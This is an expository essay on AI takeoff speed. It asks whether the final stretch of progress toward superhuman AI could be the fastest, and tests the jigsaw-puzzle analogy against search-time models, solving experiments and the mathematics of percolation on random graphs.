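# The technological singularity as a rapid transition: why the last stretch of progress might be the fastest

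## What the argument claims

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence makes technological change too fast for people to follow or predict. In most versions of the idea, a machine first equals people at intellectual work, and machines far beyond people follow soon after. Writers disagree about how soon this would happen and what progress would look like along the way. Some think AI could improve slowly for decades and then cover the remaining distance very quickly.

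The term "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam's recollection does not mention thinking machines; the mathematician I. J. Good introduced them in 1965. Good imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He expected a series of ever better designs to follow, which he called an "intelligence explosion".

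The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made superhuman intelligence part of the meaning of "singularity". Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, read von Neumann as talking about ordinary progress, which Vinge thought would bring only a glut of riches on its own. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based his expectation of a rapid transition on a comparison with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran the same trials at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between people and animals.

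Vinge also guessed that the arrival of superhuman machines might surprise even the researchers. He half-jokingly imagined them protesting that their earlier models had all been "catatonic" and that they were only adjusting some parameters. This point about how little warning there might be is separate from the comparison with evolution, which concerns the pace of events after such machines exist.

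Later accounts kept both ideas, often without distinguishing them. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, found that careful accounts of the singularity share superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, but little else. Some describe an event lasting a few hours and others a period of decades. Eden uses "discontinuity" to mean a turning point that nobody can see past, like the event horizon around a black hole. Even these three elements are not universal, since Eden cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but sees no special break in history at that point.

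People still use the term loosely. By August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were both saying that the singularity had already begun. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, preferred to speak of "the AI exponential". But people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, so AI was not yet repeatedly building its own stronger successors with little human guidance.

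The term "takeoff" is narrower than "singularity" and more useful for questions of speed. It means the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, defines a soft (slow) takeoff as one that takes years or decades and a hard (fast) takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months.

### A quick finish, a late jump and a rising growth rate

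People who argue that the last stretch of AI progress might be the fastest often compare AI research to a jigsaw puzzle. At the start, the solver tries many pieces before one fits, but near the end so few pieces and gaps remain that the solver places each piece almost at once. AI research may likewise be slow while most of the parts are missing and speed up when nearly all of them are in place.

The last stretch is the final part of the distance to a goal, such as the last tenth of the pieces needed or the step from near-human to superhuman ability. Both the goal and the scale for measuring distance have to be explicit, because the claim that the last stretch will be fast can mean any of three things.

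People who say the last stretch of progress might be the fastest may mean that it takes less time than earlier stretches of equal size. They may mean that usefulness jumps late, because a nearly complete system does little and the last part makes it valuable. Or they may mean that the growth rate rises, so that capability grows by 50% in one year, 100% in the next and 300% in the one after. Each would feel sudden to someone living through it, but they are different claims, and a small invented example can show how they differ.

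Suppose a project needs 640 equal-sized parts and begins with ten. The number of parts in place doubles every year, and the unfinished system saves its users one hour of work a week for every ten parts.

| Year | Parts in place | Parts added in the year | Growth over the year | Hours saved per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | – | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 100% | 4 |
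| 3 | 80 | 40 | 100% | 8 |
| 4 | 160 | 80 | 100% | 16 |
| 5 | 320 | 160 | 100% | 32 |
| 6 | 640 | 320 | 100% | 64 |

The team adds the last 64 parts, a tenth of the total, in about eight weeks, whereas going from 64 parts to 128 took a full year. Halfway through the schedule, at the end of year 3, the team has only an eighth of the parts. A forecaster who saw the team add 40 parts that year and assumed a constant rate would predict another 14 years of work, but the team needs only three.

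But usefulness doesn't jump when the last part is added. That part saves six minutes a week, the same as the eleventh did. The growth rate also stays at 100%, so the team adds more parts each year only because the same percentage applies to a larger total.

Progress can be fastest at the end without steady exponential growth. If the totals in successive years were 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, the yearly additions would rise from 3 to 11 while the growth rate fell from 300% to 44%.

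The same project would finish sooner if the growth rate itself rose. A textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA describes this kind of growth as capabilities doubling every month, then every week, then every day, instead of once a year as in ordinary exponential growth. If the first doubling in the example took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, the team would finish in just under two years, and the step from 320 parts to 640 would take eleven days.

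As long as the total is rising, a rising growth rate guarantees a quick finish on the same scale, because a growing percentage applies to a growing total. But a quick finish can also happen without a rising growth rate, so the fact that AI systems covered the last tenth of some scale in a few weeks is weak evidence at best that growth rates are rising.

The late jump differs from both. If a crew builds a bridge at one span a month for twenty months, the last span takes as long as the first, so there is no quick finish. But the bridge can't carry traffic until the last span is in place, so it goes from useless to fully useful in the final month.

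Some well-known statements about the singularity are more modest than they sound. Amodei's "exponential", taken literally, is the curve in the table. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a sceptical article, takes the singularity to be the point at which a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent and its intelligence "starts to grow exponentially fast". It correctly objects that this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, since an exponential curve has a finite value on every date. This is a small point, which the article itself calls a quibble, because exponential growth with a short enough doubling time would still outrun human understanding.

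### Fast growth without a break

In year 6, the hypothetical project adds as many parts as it had gathered in all the previous years. This is not a break with the past under the field's usual definition, although it would look like one to a casual observer.

The research group AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier pace. The group's example is a 2007 jump on one computer chess ratings list, equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress.

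If one discovery had taken the project in the table from 80 parts to 640 overnight at the end of year 3, that would be a discontinuity of three years, because the trend needed three doublings to get there. The actual path to 640 contains no discontinuity, because anyone who extended the doubling trend would have predicted every figure. But anyone who extended a straight line from year 5, when the project added 160 parts, would have expected 480 parts in year 6, found 640, and reported that the project was one year ahead of its trend. AI Impacts says that it uses judgment to decide how to extrapolate. This is probably unavoidable, but it means that two careful people can disagree about whether a discontinuity occurred.

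The group excludes cases in which a measure goes from zero to its first positive value. For example, the number of scooters of a given brand rises from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress but is uninformative. The same problem applies to the number of finished jigsaw puzzles on a table when the last piece goes in, and would apply to the number of human-level AI systems in the world. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* reproduces a second refinement from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who says that by "discontinuity" she usually means that one system does much better than the previous one. In her view, a sudden improvement during a model's training matters only if the finished model is much better than its predecessor.

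AI Impacts argues that even an intelligence explosion might contain no discontinuity. In Good's feedback loop, each step of progress speeds up the next. Each step would be only a little faster than the one before, but the whole process could happen so quickly that people would experience it as a jump.

The distinction affects how well people can prepare. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, covers a long-running dispute between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. It describes a slow takeoff as giving people time to test AIs slightly below human level, see how they respond and bring governments along, while a sudden one gives little warning. Unlike a true discontinuity, fast but continuous growth still produces slightly weaker systems to test, but the time for testing them may shrink from years to weeks.

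### Before human-level AI and after it

So far the goal has been a fixed number of parts. In AI the choice of goal matters a good deal, because "the last stretch" can mean the progress leading up to human-level AI or the progress beyond it.

Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, gave separate names to two hypotheses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. "Sudden emergence" is the hypothesis that AGI arrives abruptly. A wiki entry, *Sudden emergence*, describes a run of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a leap to an extremely capable one, a discontinuity to AGI "rather than from" it. "Explosive aftermath" is the hypothesis that capabilities increase very rapidly once AGI exists. People have used "hard takeoff" for both, often without indicating which they meant.

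Sudden emergence and an explosive aftermath could each happen without the other. Researchers might find one missing method next year that makes a mediocre system as able as a person within a month, but if further gains then needed new chip factories and a decade of experiments, the aftermath would be slow. Alternatively, AI might take over a tenth of research work, then a third, then nearly all of it, over many years and in public view. Its arrival would be gradual, but progress might still become explosive at the end. Vinge's joke about the catatonic models concerns sudden emergence, and Good's run of ever better designs concerns the explosive aftermath. An argument for one doesn't support the other without a further step connecting them.

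*How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, by the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar distinction about the research process. It asks how abruptly, in calendar time, research shifts from human-driven to AI-driven progress, and separately how much faster the AI-driven progress initially is. A handover that takes ten years could lead to very fast progress, while one that takes a month could lead to progress barely faster than before.

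### What the jigsaw has to match

The analogy can support a conclusion about AI only if the features that make a jigsaw speed up have counterparts in AI research.

A jigsaw has a fixed number of pieces, and all of them are in the box from the start. In AI, the pieces might be training methods, kinds of data, amounts of computing power, or separate abilities such as memory and planning. The analogy is fairly good if everything necessary already exists and only has to be combined. If somebody still has to invent one of the pieces, having filled the other gaps does not help much.

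The picture on a jigsaw's lid shows the solver what the result will look like and roughly where a patch of sky belongs. AI researchers know from the example of human beings that general intelligence is possible, but they have no plan showing where each part goes. Parts already in place can partly replace the picture, as they do for someone who has lost the lid, but only if each one narrows the options for those that remain. The argument depends on research working this way, and how far it does is an open question.

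The person solving a jigsaw stays the same throughout, so any speedup must come from the state of the puzzle. In AI research, by contrast, the number of researchers and their funding can grow, and AI systems now do part of the work. If progress speeds up at the end because AI is doing the research, that is a rising growth rate of the sort Good had in mind, and the jigsaw is the wrong analogy for it.

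The jigsaw analogy can illustrate a quick finish, provided that jigsaws really do go faster at the end, which anyone can check by timing one. It gives no reason to expect a late jump in usefulness, because a puzzle with 999 of its 1,000 pieces already shows practically the whole picture. It also gives no reason to expect an explosion after human-level AI, because nothing happens after a jigsaw is finished. Human-level AI lacks a jigsaw's clear point of completion, and nobody thinks development would stop there.

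## Does a jigsaw puzzle really go faster at the end?

People who expect a jigsaw to speed up usually reason that the solver has fewer and fewer loose pieces to search through. A blogger at the University of Waikato in New Zealand gave this explanation after spending three months on a 1,000-piece street map of Paris. On some nights the blogger struggled to place even three pieces, but the last 50 went in very quickly on the final evening.

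### The shrinking search

In the simplest model, the time needed to find the next piece is proportional to the number of pieces left. This is a reasonable starting point because, as *Designing a test battery for real-world visual search* (Sherman, Clarke and Hughes, 2025) notes, laboratory studies often find a straight-line relationship between search time and the number of items on display.

Let c be the search time per loose piece. In a puzzle of n pieces, the first piece takes cn, the second takes c(n − 1), and so on down to c for the last. The total is

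c × (n + (n − 1) + … + 2 + 1) = c·n(n + 1)/2.

A 1,000-piece puzzle therefore takes 500,500c. The first 100 pieces take 95,050c, about 19% of the time, and the last 100 take 5,050c, about 1%. In any large puzzle, the last fraction f of the pieces takes roughly f² of the time, so the second half takes about a quarter of the total.

Progress looks slow for most of the job. If the whole puzzle takes 20 hours, the solver has placed only about 293 of the 1,000 pieces after ten. A forecaster who assumed a constant rate would predict another 24 hours of work instead of the actual ten. Once half the pieces are placed, even the percentage growth rate rises, but only because the pile is running out. The rise is therefore not evidence that growth will continue beyond the last piece.

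The model also implies that big puzzles are much harder than small ones. *Don't let this piece puzzle you*, an article in the Dutch econometrics magazine De Econometrist, assumes that the solver finds the right piece about halfway through the pile on average. A four-piece puzzle then needs three tries, while a 51,300-piece puzzle made by Kodak needs over 650 million. The Kodak puzzle has almost 13,000 times as many pieces but needs over 210 million times as many tries.

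The finish would be faster still if the assembled part helped too. In *What is the Time Estimate for Completing a 1000-Piece Jigsaw Puzzle?*, Physics Forums user anemone set a calculus exercise in which the next piece takes 3(1000 − x)/(1000 + x) minutes once x pieces are in place. The top of the fraction shrinks with the pile of loose pieces, and the bottom grows with the assembled part. Under this formula, the puzzle takes about 19 hours, with 23% of the time spent on the first 100 pieces and 0.7% on the last 100. However, nobody fitted the formula to a real puzzle.

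The simplest model has no minimum time per piece, which is an obvious fault. If c is a tenth of a second, the 1,000-piece puzzle takes 13.9 hours and the last piece takes a tenth of a second. A real solver has to pick the piece up, turn it round and press it in. Five seconds of handling per piece barely changes the result for a solver with one huge pile, but it matters a good deal once searches become short.

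### What sorting does to the curve

Most people sort the pieces by colour, pattern or shape, then search only the group the next piece should belong to.

Suppose the solver sorts 1,000 pieces into ten equal piles and finishes each pile before starting the next. A pile of 100 takes 5,050c, so the ten piles take 50,500c, about a tenth of the original search time. The solver speeds up within each pile but slows down again at the start of the next. Every pile takes equally long, so the solver doesn't speed up over the puzzle as a whole.

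The solver could instead take one piece from each pile in turn. All the piles would then shrink together, and the searches would still get about a hundred times shorter between the beginning and the end. But the searches are now so short that much of the time goes to handling, which doesn't speed up. The table uses a tenth of a second of search per loose piece and, where it includes handling, five seconds of handling per piece.

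| How the solver works | Total time | First 100 pieces | Last 100 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pile, search time only | 13.9 hours | 19% | 1% |
| One pile, with handling | 15.3 hours | 18% | 2% |
| Ten piles in rotation, with handling | 2.8 hours | 14% | 6% |
| Ten piles one after another, with handling | 2.8 hours | 10% | 10% |

Solvers also spend time sorting the pieces before they place any. If timing began when the solver opened the box, the start would be slower than it is in the table.

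*How much harder is a 500 piece puzzle than a 100 piece*, by the puzzle seller Artifact Puzzles, gives a simple example of how sorting saves work. Sorting a 500-piece puzzle into five colour piles turns it into something like five 100-piece puzzles, so it takes five times the work of one 100-piece puzzle rather than 25 times. Separating out the border helps less, cutting the number of tries for a 2,000-piece puzzle by 16% on De Econometrist's figures (the article rounds this up to "approximately 20%").

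A writer at Freethought Blogs takes the idea further. A solver could separate land from sky, then foreground from background, and keep dividing until every group is tiny. The work per piece would then grow only with the logarithm of the puzzle's size. It would no longer depend on how many pieces were left, so the solver wouldn't speed up at all. The writer expects this to fail on very large puzzles, where the groups would be too alike to tell apart.

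In *Urban Maths*, a column from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, Rob Ashmore assumed an S-shaped curve instead. The time to place a piece stays near a minimum in small groups, climbs steeply in medium-sized ones and levels off in large ones. The solver therefore speeds up as a group shrinks through the medium sizes, and the last few pieces all take about the same time. The number of groups affected the total time more than anything else in the model. Ashmore says he has no empirical evidence for the curve, but it seems closer to real solving than a search time that falls to zero.

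Not everyone sorts their pieces. In WYZA's *Different strategies for different puzzles*, a puzzler named McLeod finds sorting worthwhile for puzzles of 2,000 pieces or more but unnecessary for 500, when all the pieces fit on the table in plain view.

### Why the middle can be the hardest part

A solver can also pick up a loose piece and look for where it belongs. How long this takes depends on the number of open edges, meaning the sides of placed pieces that have no neighbour yet. This number rises at first and then falls.

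A new piece that touches one placed piece covers one open edge and exposes three more, a net gain of two. A piece that touches two placed pieces leaves the number of open edges unchanged, and one that fills a hole surrounded on all sides removes four. *Observations on Solving a Jigsaw Puzzle*, a web page about one household's puzzles, works through an example with six rows and six columns. The finished border has 16 open edges. After six more pieces there are 28, and just before the last piece there are four.

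The same thing happens if the solver fills in the puzzle at random, perhaps by matching pieces to the picture on the box. When a share p of the pieces is in place, each join in the finished puzzle has a 2p(1 − p) chance of having a piece on one side and a gap on the other. A puzzle of 25 by 40 pieces has 1,935 joins, so it would have about 350 of these open edges with a tenth of the pieces in place, nearly 970 at the halfway point, and 350 again with a tenth left.

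A solver who worked only in this way would be slowest in the middle, and about as quick over the last tenth as over the first. This pattern fits the Paris map better than the simplest model does. The University of Waikato blogger found the border and the river Seine easy, since both are lines in which each piece has few possible neighbours. Progress on the streets then kept slowing until close to the end.

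### Simulations and timings

Zhao and Zheng (2024), in *Solving Jigsaw Puzzles using Iterative Random Sampling*, simulated a puzzle of 10 by 10 pieces. At each iteration their program drew two pieces at random, joined them if they were neighbours, and returned them to the pool, where joined pieces counted as one. In one run, the pieces merged slowly until about iteration 1,250 and then much faster until the program finished at about 1,450. Over 20 runs, the program needed an average of 972 iterations to halve the number of separate pieces and 1,313 to finish. The first half of the job took 74% of the time, compared with 75% in the shrinking-search model.

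The close match is not very surprising. Only 180 of the 4,950 possible pairs in a fresh puzzle of this size are neighbours, so the program needs 27 or 28 draws on average to make the first join. As pieces merge, the number of possible pairs falls with the square of the number of separate pieces, while the number of neighbouring pairs falls roughly in proportion to it. The average wait for a join therefore shrinks about as fast as the pool does. (Part of the late rush also comes from clusters joining up, which in the 1,000-piece simulation in Freethought Blogs' *The physics of jigsaw puzzles* (2021) happens between 500 and 750 pieces.)

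The simulation confirms the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence about people because the program doesn't use the picture or keep track of which pairs it has already tried. Even in the simulation, comparing more pieces at once makes the speedup at the end smaller. When the program drew 20 pieces at a time instead of two, the first half of the job took 65% of the iterations.

Some of the evidence from people compares whole puzzles of different sizes. The Freethought Blogs writer spent 24 hours on a picture cut into 2,500 pieces and 50 minutes on the same picture cut into 250. Ten times as many pieces took about 29 times as long, where the simplest model would give about 100. Familiarity with the picture helped on the smaller puzzle, so the true ratio is probably lower. A reader who commented at Artifact Puzzles did one design in 300 and 750 pieces and found that the time grew as the number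 of pieces to the power of 1.5.

*Solving Pictorial Jigsaw Puzzle by Stigmergy-inspired Internet-based Human Collective Intelligence* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger experiment, in which 52 people, most of them students, played 350 rounds of an online jigsaw, alone or in groups of up to ten. Nobody was shown the finished picture. The fastest solo player took 108 seconds with 16 pieces, and the fastest with 100 pieces took 1,432 seconds, so the best solo time grew roughly as the number of pieces to the power of 1.4.

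These are rough figures from very different puzzles, but they all suggest that the solving time grows faster than the number of pieces and more slowly than its square. If the time for each piece depended only on how many were left, a power of 1.5 would mean that the last tenth of the pieces still went quickly, taking about 3% of the total time instead of 1%.

But Shen and colleagues also measured the share of correct joins that players had found as each game went on, and these results are harder to reconcile with a speed-up. On the 100-piece puzzles, this share rose in a roughly straight line until it passed 85%, both for people playing alone and for groups. In the shrinking-search model, a player would have only 29% of the pieces in place halfway through the time and would reach 85% with about 2% of the time left.

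Counting joins also makes the end of the game look faster, because an early piece usually makes one join, while a piece dropped into a hole can make four. If joins accumulated at a steady rate, the players were probably placing pieces more slowly as the game went on, at least until the last 15% of the joins. The groups had unusual help, since each member worked on a separate copy while the software passed on joins that others had found. But this can't explain the steady rate for people playing alone.

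*Observations on Solving a Jigsaw Puzzle* describes a household's photo log of a 1,500-piece puzzle showing a diagram of the cosmos. Two people finished it in about 48 hours over eight days, taking 14 photographs along the way. They had placed 697 pieces by the fourth photograph and 1,403 by the tenth. The last 97 pieces took the remaining four of the 14 intervals, though under the shrinking-search model they should have taken about 12 minutes.

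The writer treats the intervals as roughly equal, at three and a half hours each, but they probably weren't, because the last one covers a single piece. This is also only one puzzle in one house, and it is about as strong a piece of evidence as the Paris map, which showed the opposite.

### Easy pieces first

When a puzzle slows down at the end, one likely reason is that people place the easiest pieces first. They start with the border, the lettering and the brightly coloured objects, which leaves the pieces they couldn't identify. The remaining pieces are therefore harder to place on average, even though there are fewer of them.

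A 1,000-piece landscape might have 900 pieces that show buildings and people and 100 that show plain blue sky. The solver places the 900 detailed pieces first, at 20 seconds each, which takes five hours. The sky pieces all look the same, so the solver has to try each one in different gaps until it fits, at three seconds a try. The first sky piece takes about two and a half minutes on average, and all 100 take a little over two hours, so the last tenth of the puzzle takes 30% of the total time.

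The search still shrinks in this example. The last ten sky pieces take less than two minutes in total, so the puzzle speeds up over the final ten pieces even though it slows down over the final hundred. Someone could correctly report either, depending on which stretch they remembered or timed. The same could easily be true of the Paris map, where the blogger's most vivid memory is of the last 20 pieces.

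### The assumptions behind the analogy

In the simplest model, a quick finish depends on five assumptions: the set of pieces is finite and complete, the picture is known, each fit is quick to check, the pieces are similarly difficult, and the solver works at a constant speed. For research on intelligence, some of these assumptions are much more doubtful than others.

The set of pieces is probably the weakest point of the analogy. Researchers may still have to invent some of the pieces and, just as seriously, the box may contain pieces that don't belong. If someone mixes 10,000 stray pieces into a 1,000-piece jigsaw and the solver can't tell them apart, the search for a particular piece goes from 11,000 pieces at the start to 10,001 at the end. That removes almost all of the speed-up, because the last 100 pieces take 9.6% of the time and the first 100 take 10.4%.

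The end can be slower if useful items run out while useless ones remain. In *Attention directs actions in visual foraging* (Tünnermann and Schubö, 2025), 20 people tapped 42 targets on a tablet that also showed 42 similar objects to avoid. The typical gap between taps was 0.7 seconds, but the last target took 8.8 seconds on average. This is only a loose parallel to an ordinary jigsaw, where every remaining piece has a place. The task may be closer to research, where finding a good idea doesn't remove the unpromising ones, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

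The effect of knowing the picture is less clear, because it should speed up the whole puzzle but not necessarily the end more than the beginning. Lacking a picture could in principle make the end relatively faster, since the assembled part would gradually show the solver what was missing. The players in the experiment by Shen and colleagues had no picture, but they progressed steadily up to 85%, which gives little support to this idea. AI researchers have no detailed picture to follow either.

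A quick check means the solver can tell at once whether a piece is in the right place. In *Search Time when Solving Random Jigsaw Puzzles with a Planted Solution*, Edmonds, Edmonds and Mertz studied puzzles in which many pieces fit together locally but, almost always, only one complete arrangement works. Their program had to keep track of every arrangement that might still be correct. For most orders of placing the pieces, including border first, the number of these arrangements grew exponentially and fell to one only at the end. The number stayed close to one if the program built a rectangle outward from a corner, where each new piece usually has to match two neighbours.

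Such a puzzle could also finish suddenly, but a solver might never get through the middle. Research on intelligence probably contains both kinds of check. A team can test some changes on a small model within hours. It may not learn whether they still help at full size, or alongside other changes, until it has paid for a much larger experiment.

It is also doubtful that the problems are similarly difficult, for the same reason as in the landscape puzzle. Researchers prefer problems they think they can solve, so the ones left at the end are likely to be harder than average. The added difficulty could cancel or outweigh the gain from having fewer problems left.

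The assumption of constant speed is almost certainly false as well, since AI now does part of the research, but this error may lead us to underestimate how fast the finish will be. A solver who gets faster with every piece could finish quickly even if most of the remaining pieces were blue sky, which is hard to place.

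## When partial solutions suddenly join up

People usually assemble a jigsaw in separate patches, such as a window and part of a tree, that later join. Joining patches can speed up the puzzle even if each loose piece takes just as long to find. Research might work similarly, with scattered results that look unimpressive for years until there are enough connections to combine them.

In the mathematics of random networks, adding connections steadily can have a sudden effect. The effect begins at a threshold, a value of an input at which the outcome changes in kind even though the input changes smoothly.

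### Linking points at random

Suppose someone takes a million separate points and links random pairs, one pair at a time. A cluster is a set of points that can all reach one another along links. Spencer's *The Giant Component* describes a computer run in which the largest cluster had 168 points after 400,000 links and 309,433 after 600,000.

The threshold lies between these figures, at 500,000 links, where the average point has one link because each link joins two points. Erdős and Rényi (1960), in *On the evolution of random graphs*, worked out what happens there. An exploration that starts at one point and follows links outward soon dies out if each point leads on average to less than one new point. If the average is more than one, the exploration may continue until it has covered a large share of the network.

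Let c be the average number of links per point and y the share of all points in the largest cluster. A point is outside that cluster only if none of its links leads into it. In a very large network the chance of this is e^(−cy), so

1 − y = e^(−cy).

When c, the average number of links per point, is 1 or less, the only solution is y = 0. Above 1, the largest cluster's share rises steeply but without a jump. Just past the threshold, the share is about twice the excess of c over 1, so it is about 2% at 1.01 links per point. It reaches about 18% at 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2.

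Only one cluster becomes this large, because two large clusters soon merge. If each held a tenth of the points, every new link would have a 2% chance of joining them, so they would typically merge within 50 links or so. In another of Spencer's runs, with 100,000 points, adding only 2% more links merged the five largest clusters, and the size of the largest rose from about 2,500 points to about 9,100.

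But the last points are slow to join. By Erdős and Rényi's formula, connecting all n points takes about ½ n ln n links, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million points this is 6.9 million links, although the largest cluster already holds 80% of the points after one million. Joining the last fifth of the points therefore takes almost six times as many links as joining the first four fifths. Progress in a random graph can be sudden partway through, but on this measure the last stretch is the slowest.

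### People with pieces of a puzzle

Combining ideas usually takes more than one kind of link. Two results have to fit together, and someone has to know about both. Brummitt, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Jigsaw percolation*, built a model with both requirements. ("Percolation" is the mathematical study of how connections spread through a network.)

Suppose each of n people holds one piece of a puzzle. A "people graph" records who knows whom, and a "puzzle graph" records which pieces fit together. In the first round, two people merge their pieces if they know each other and their pieces fit. In later rounds, two groups merge if someone in one knows someone in the other, and some piece in one fits some piece in the other. The acquaintances don't have to be the people who hold the matching pieces.

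For example, suppose Ann's piece fits Cara's, but Ann and Cara have never met. Ben knows Cara, but his piece doesn't fit hers. If Ann and Ben have already merged, Cara can join them, because Ben knows her and Ann's piece fits hers. Merging therefore gets easier as groups grow. Two groups of ten have 100 pairs of people who might know each other and 100 pairs of pieces that might fit. When acquaintances and fitting pieces are both rare, the two groups are about 10,000 times as likely to merge as two individuals.

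The rounds continue until no groups can merge. The puzzle counts as solved only if everyone is then in one group. If no two acquaintances have pieces that fit, no groups ever merge, however many links there are of each kind.

### The threshold for a million people

Suppose chance decides both graphs. Any two people know each other with probability p1, and any two pieces fit with probability p2. Slivken (2015), in *Jigsaw percolation on Erdös-Rényi random graphs*, and Bollobás, Riordan and colleagues (2017), in *The threshold for jigsaw percolation on random graphs*, located the threshold up to a constant factor. Cooley, Kapetanopoulos and Makai (2018), in *The sharp threshold for jigsaw percolation in random graphs*, then found it exactly:

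p1 · p2 = 1/(4n ln n).

As n grows, the chance of solving the puzzle tends to zero if the product is any fixed percentage below this value, and to one if it is any fixed percentage above. The result assumes that the links are independent of one another. The puzzle can be solved only if both graphs are connected, meaning that a chain of acquaintances joins any two people and a chain of fits joins any two pieces. The theorem therefore assumes connected graphs above the threshold, and requires p1 and p2 each to be at least ln n/n.

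For a million people, ln n is about 13.8, so the product of p1 and p2 must be about 1.81 × 10⁻⁸. If p1 and p2 are equal, each is about 0.000135, which gives the average person about 135 acquaintances and the average piece about 135 possible neighbours. Both are well above the 14 or so needed for connection. Only the product matters, so 1,000 possible neighbours per piece and 18 acquaintances per person would also be enough.

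Even at the threshold, only about 9,000 pairs of people in the whole population know each other and hold matching pieces. About 98% of people are still alone after the first round.

Suppose each piece has its 135 possible neighbours from the start, while people get to know each other gradually. Below the threshold, Cooley and colleagues estimate the size x of the largest group from the equation 2xN · e^(−xN) = n^(−1/x), where N = n · p1 · p2. For a million people, the equation gives these sizes.

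| Acquaintances per person | Share of the threshold | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 50% | 6 |
| 121 | 90% | 13 |
| 133 | 99% | 20 |
| 135 | 100% | 28 |
| Slightly more | Over 100% | Everyone |

If people made one new acquaintance a month, the largest group after ten years would have about 13 members. Just over a year later, the whole population could solve the puzzle. Anyone forecasting from the size of the largest group would have almost no warning.

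These figures come from formulas for very large numbers of people, so they are rough even for a million. Brummitt and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with a ring puzzle, in which each piece fits only two others. Half the attempts succeeded when each pair of people had about an 11% chance of knowing each other, whereas the formula for large rings gives 24%. The true threshold for a million people could be quite different from 135, and the change would be less abrupt than the table suggests.

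### A rare seed that spreads

The number 28 in the table is 2 ln n, and it marks a bottleneck in a group's growth. When a group of k people gains a member, the newcomer may know an outsider whose piece fits one already in the group. Or someone else in the group may know an outsider whose piece fits the newcomer's. At the threshold, each newcomer brings in about k/(2 ln n) more people on average. For a group of ten, that is 0.36 people, so most small groups stop growing. At 28 people the average reaches one, and growth can sustain itself, for the same reason that exploration of a random graph can keep going when points have more than one link on average.

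Few groups get that far, but a million people provide a million places to start, and one lucky group is enough. Gravner and Sivakoff (2017), in *Nucleation scaling in jigsaw percolation*, compare this to nucleation, in which a small crystal forms and then spreads through a liquid. They simulated puzzles of 160,000 pieces on a square grid with opposite edges joined. Most of the grid stayed divided into tiny groups, while a few favourable spots produced large groups that grew unstoppably.

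In these simulations all the links exist from the beginning, so the seed is rare but doesn't have to appear late. If links accumulate over time, as in the table, the seed comes late because a large enough one is very unlikely until the number of links is close to the threshold.

Once the seed exists, growth can be extremely fast. In the example with a million people, a simple calculation from averages shows a group of 100 growing to about 280 members in one round, then to 1,450, 32,000 and 970,000 in the next three. This happens because people already have far more links than they have been able to use. The 135 acquaintances and 135 possible neighbours were of little use while everyone was in a tiny group, but they let almost everyone join a large one. The random graph has no such unused links, so its last points join slowly.

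### Puzzles that stay slow or never finish

Crossing the threshold doesn't always bring a quick finish. On a ring, a solved stretch can grow only at its two ends. Gravner and Sivakoff proved that a ring puzzle takes longest to solve just above the threshold, where the number of rounds is roughly proportional to n, the number of people. With twice as many acquaintances, it falls to roughly the square root of n. For a million people, that means something like a thousand rounds instead of a million. When both graphs are random, Cooley and colleagues put the maximum at about 2 ln n rounds, or 28 for a million people.

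The ring also needs far more acquaintances, because a group has so few places where a new piece could fit. For a million people, the formula for large rings gives roughly 119,000 acquaintances each.

Brummitt and colleagues studied networks in which a few people have far more contacts than everyone else, as in many real social networks. The share of people with k contacts follows a power law, falling roughly as k^(−α) with α above 2. If each piece fits only a limited number of others, the chance that such a network solves the puzzle falls to zero as the network grows.

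A purely random network with a fixed average number of contacts also fails on these puzzles, so the problem seems to be too few links overall, which a few hubs can't make up for. Brummitt and colleagues point out that real scientific networks have roughly this shape, with a few well-connected hubs, and solve problems anyway, so the model must leave out something important. The missing factor could be that some ideas fit with a great many others, or that a scientist's collaborators often know each other, which would make it easier for a small group to get started.

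### What carries over to research

The model shows that sudden completion is possible without a sudden cause. Nobody in the model has a brilliant idea or works faster, and the number of links can rise at a constant rate. This answers the objection that a rapid finish to AI research would require an equally dramatic breakthrough just before it.

It gives no reason to think that AI research is close to such a threshold. Nobody knows how many pieces general intelligence requires or how many of them fit together, so nobody can calculate where the threshold would be. A lack of visible progress doesn't help locate it either, since the largest group is tiny at half the threshold and still tiny at 90%. If the links stopped accumulating at 90%, the puzzle would stay unsolved. Current AI systems already combine many abilities, which looks more like a large group that keeps growing than like a million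 separate pieces.

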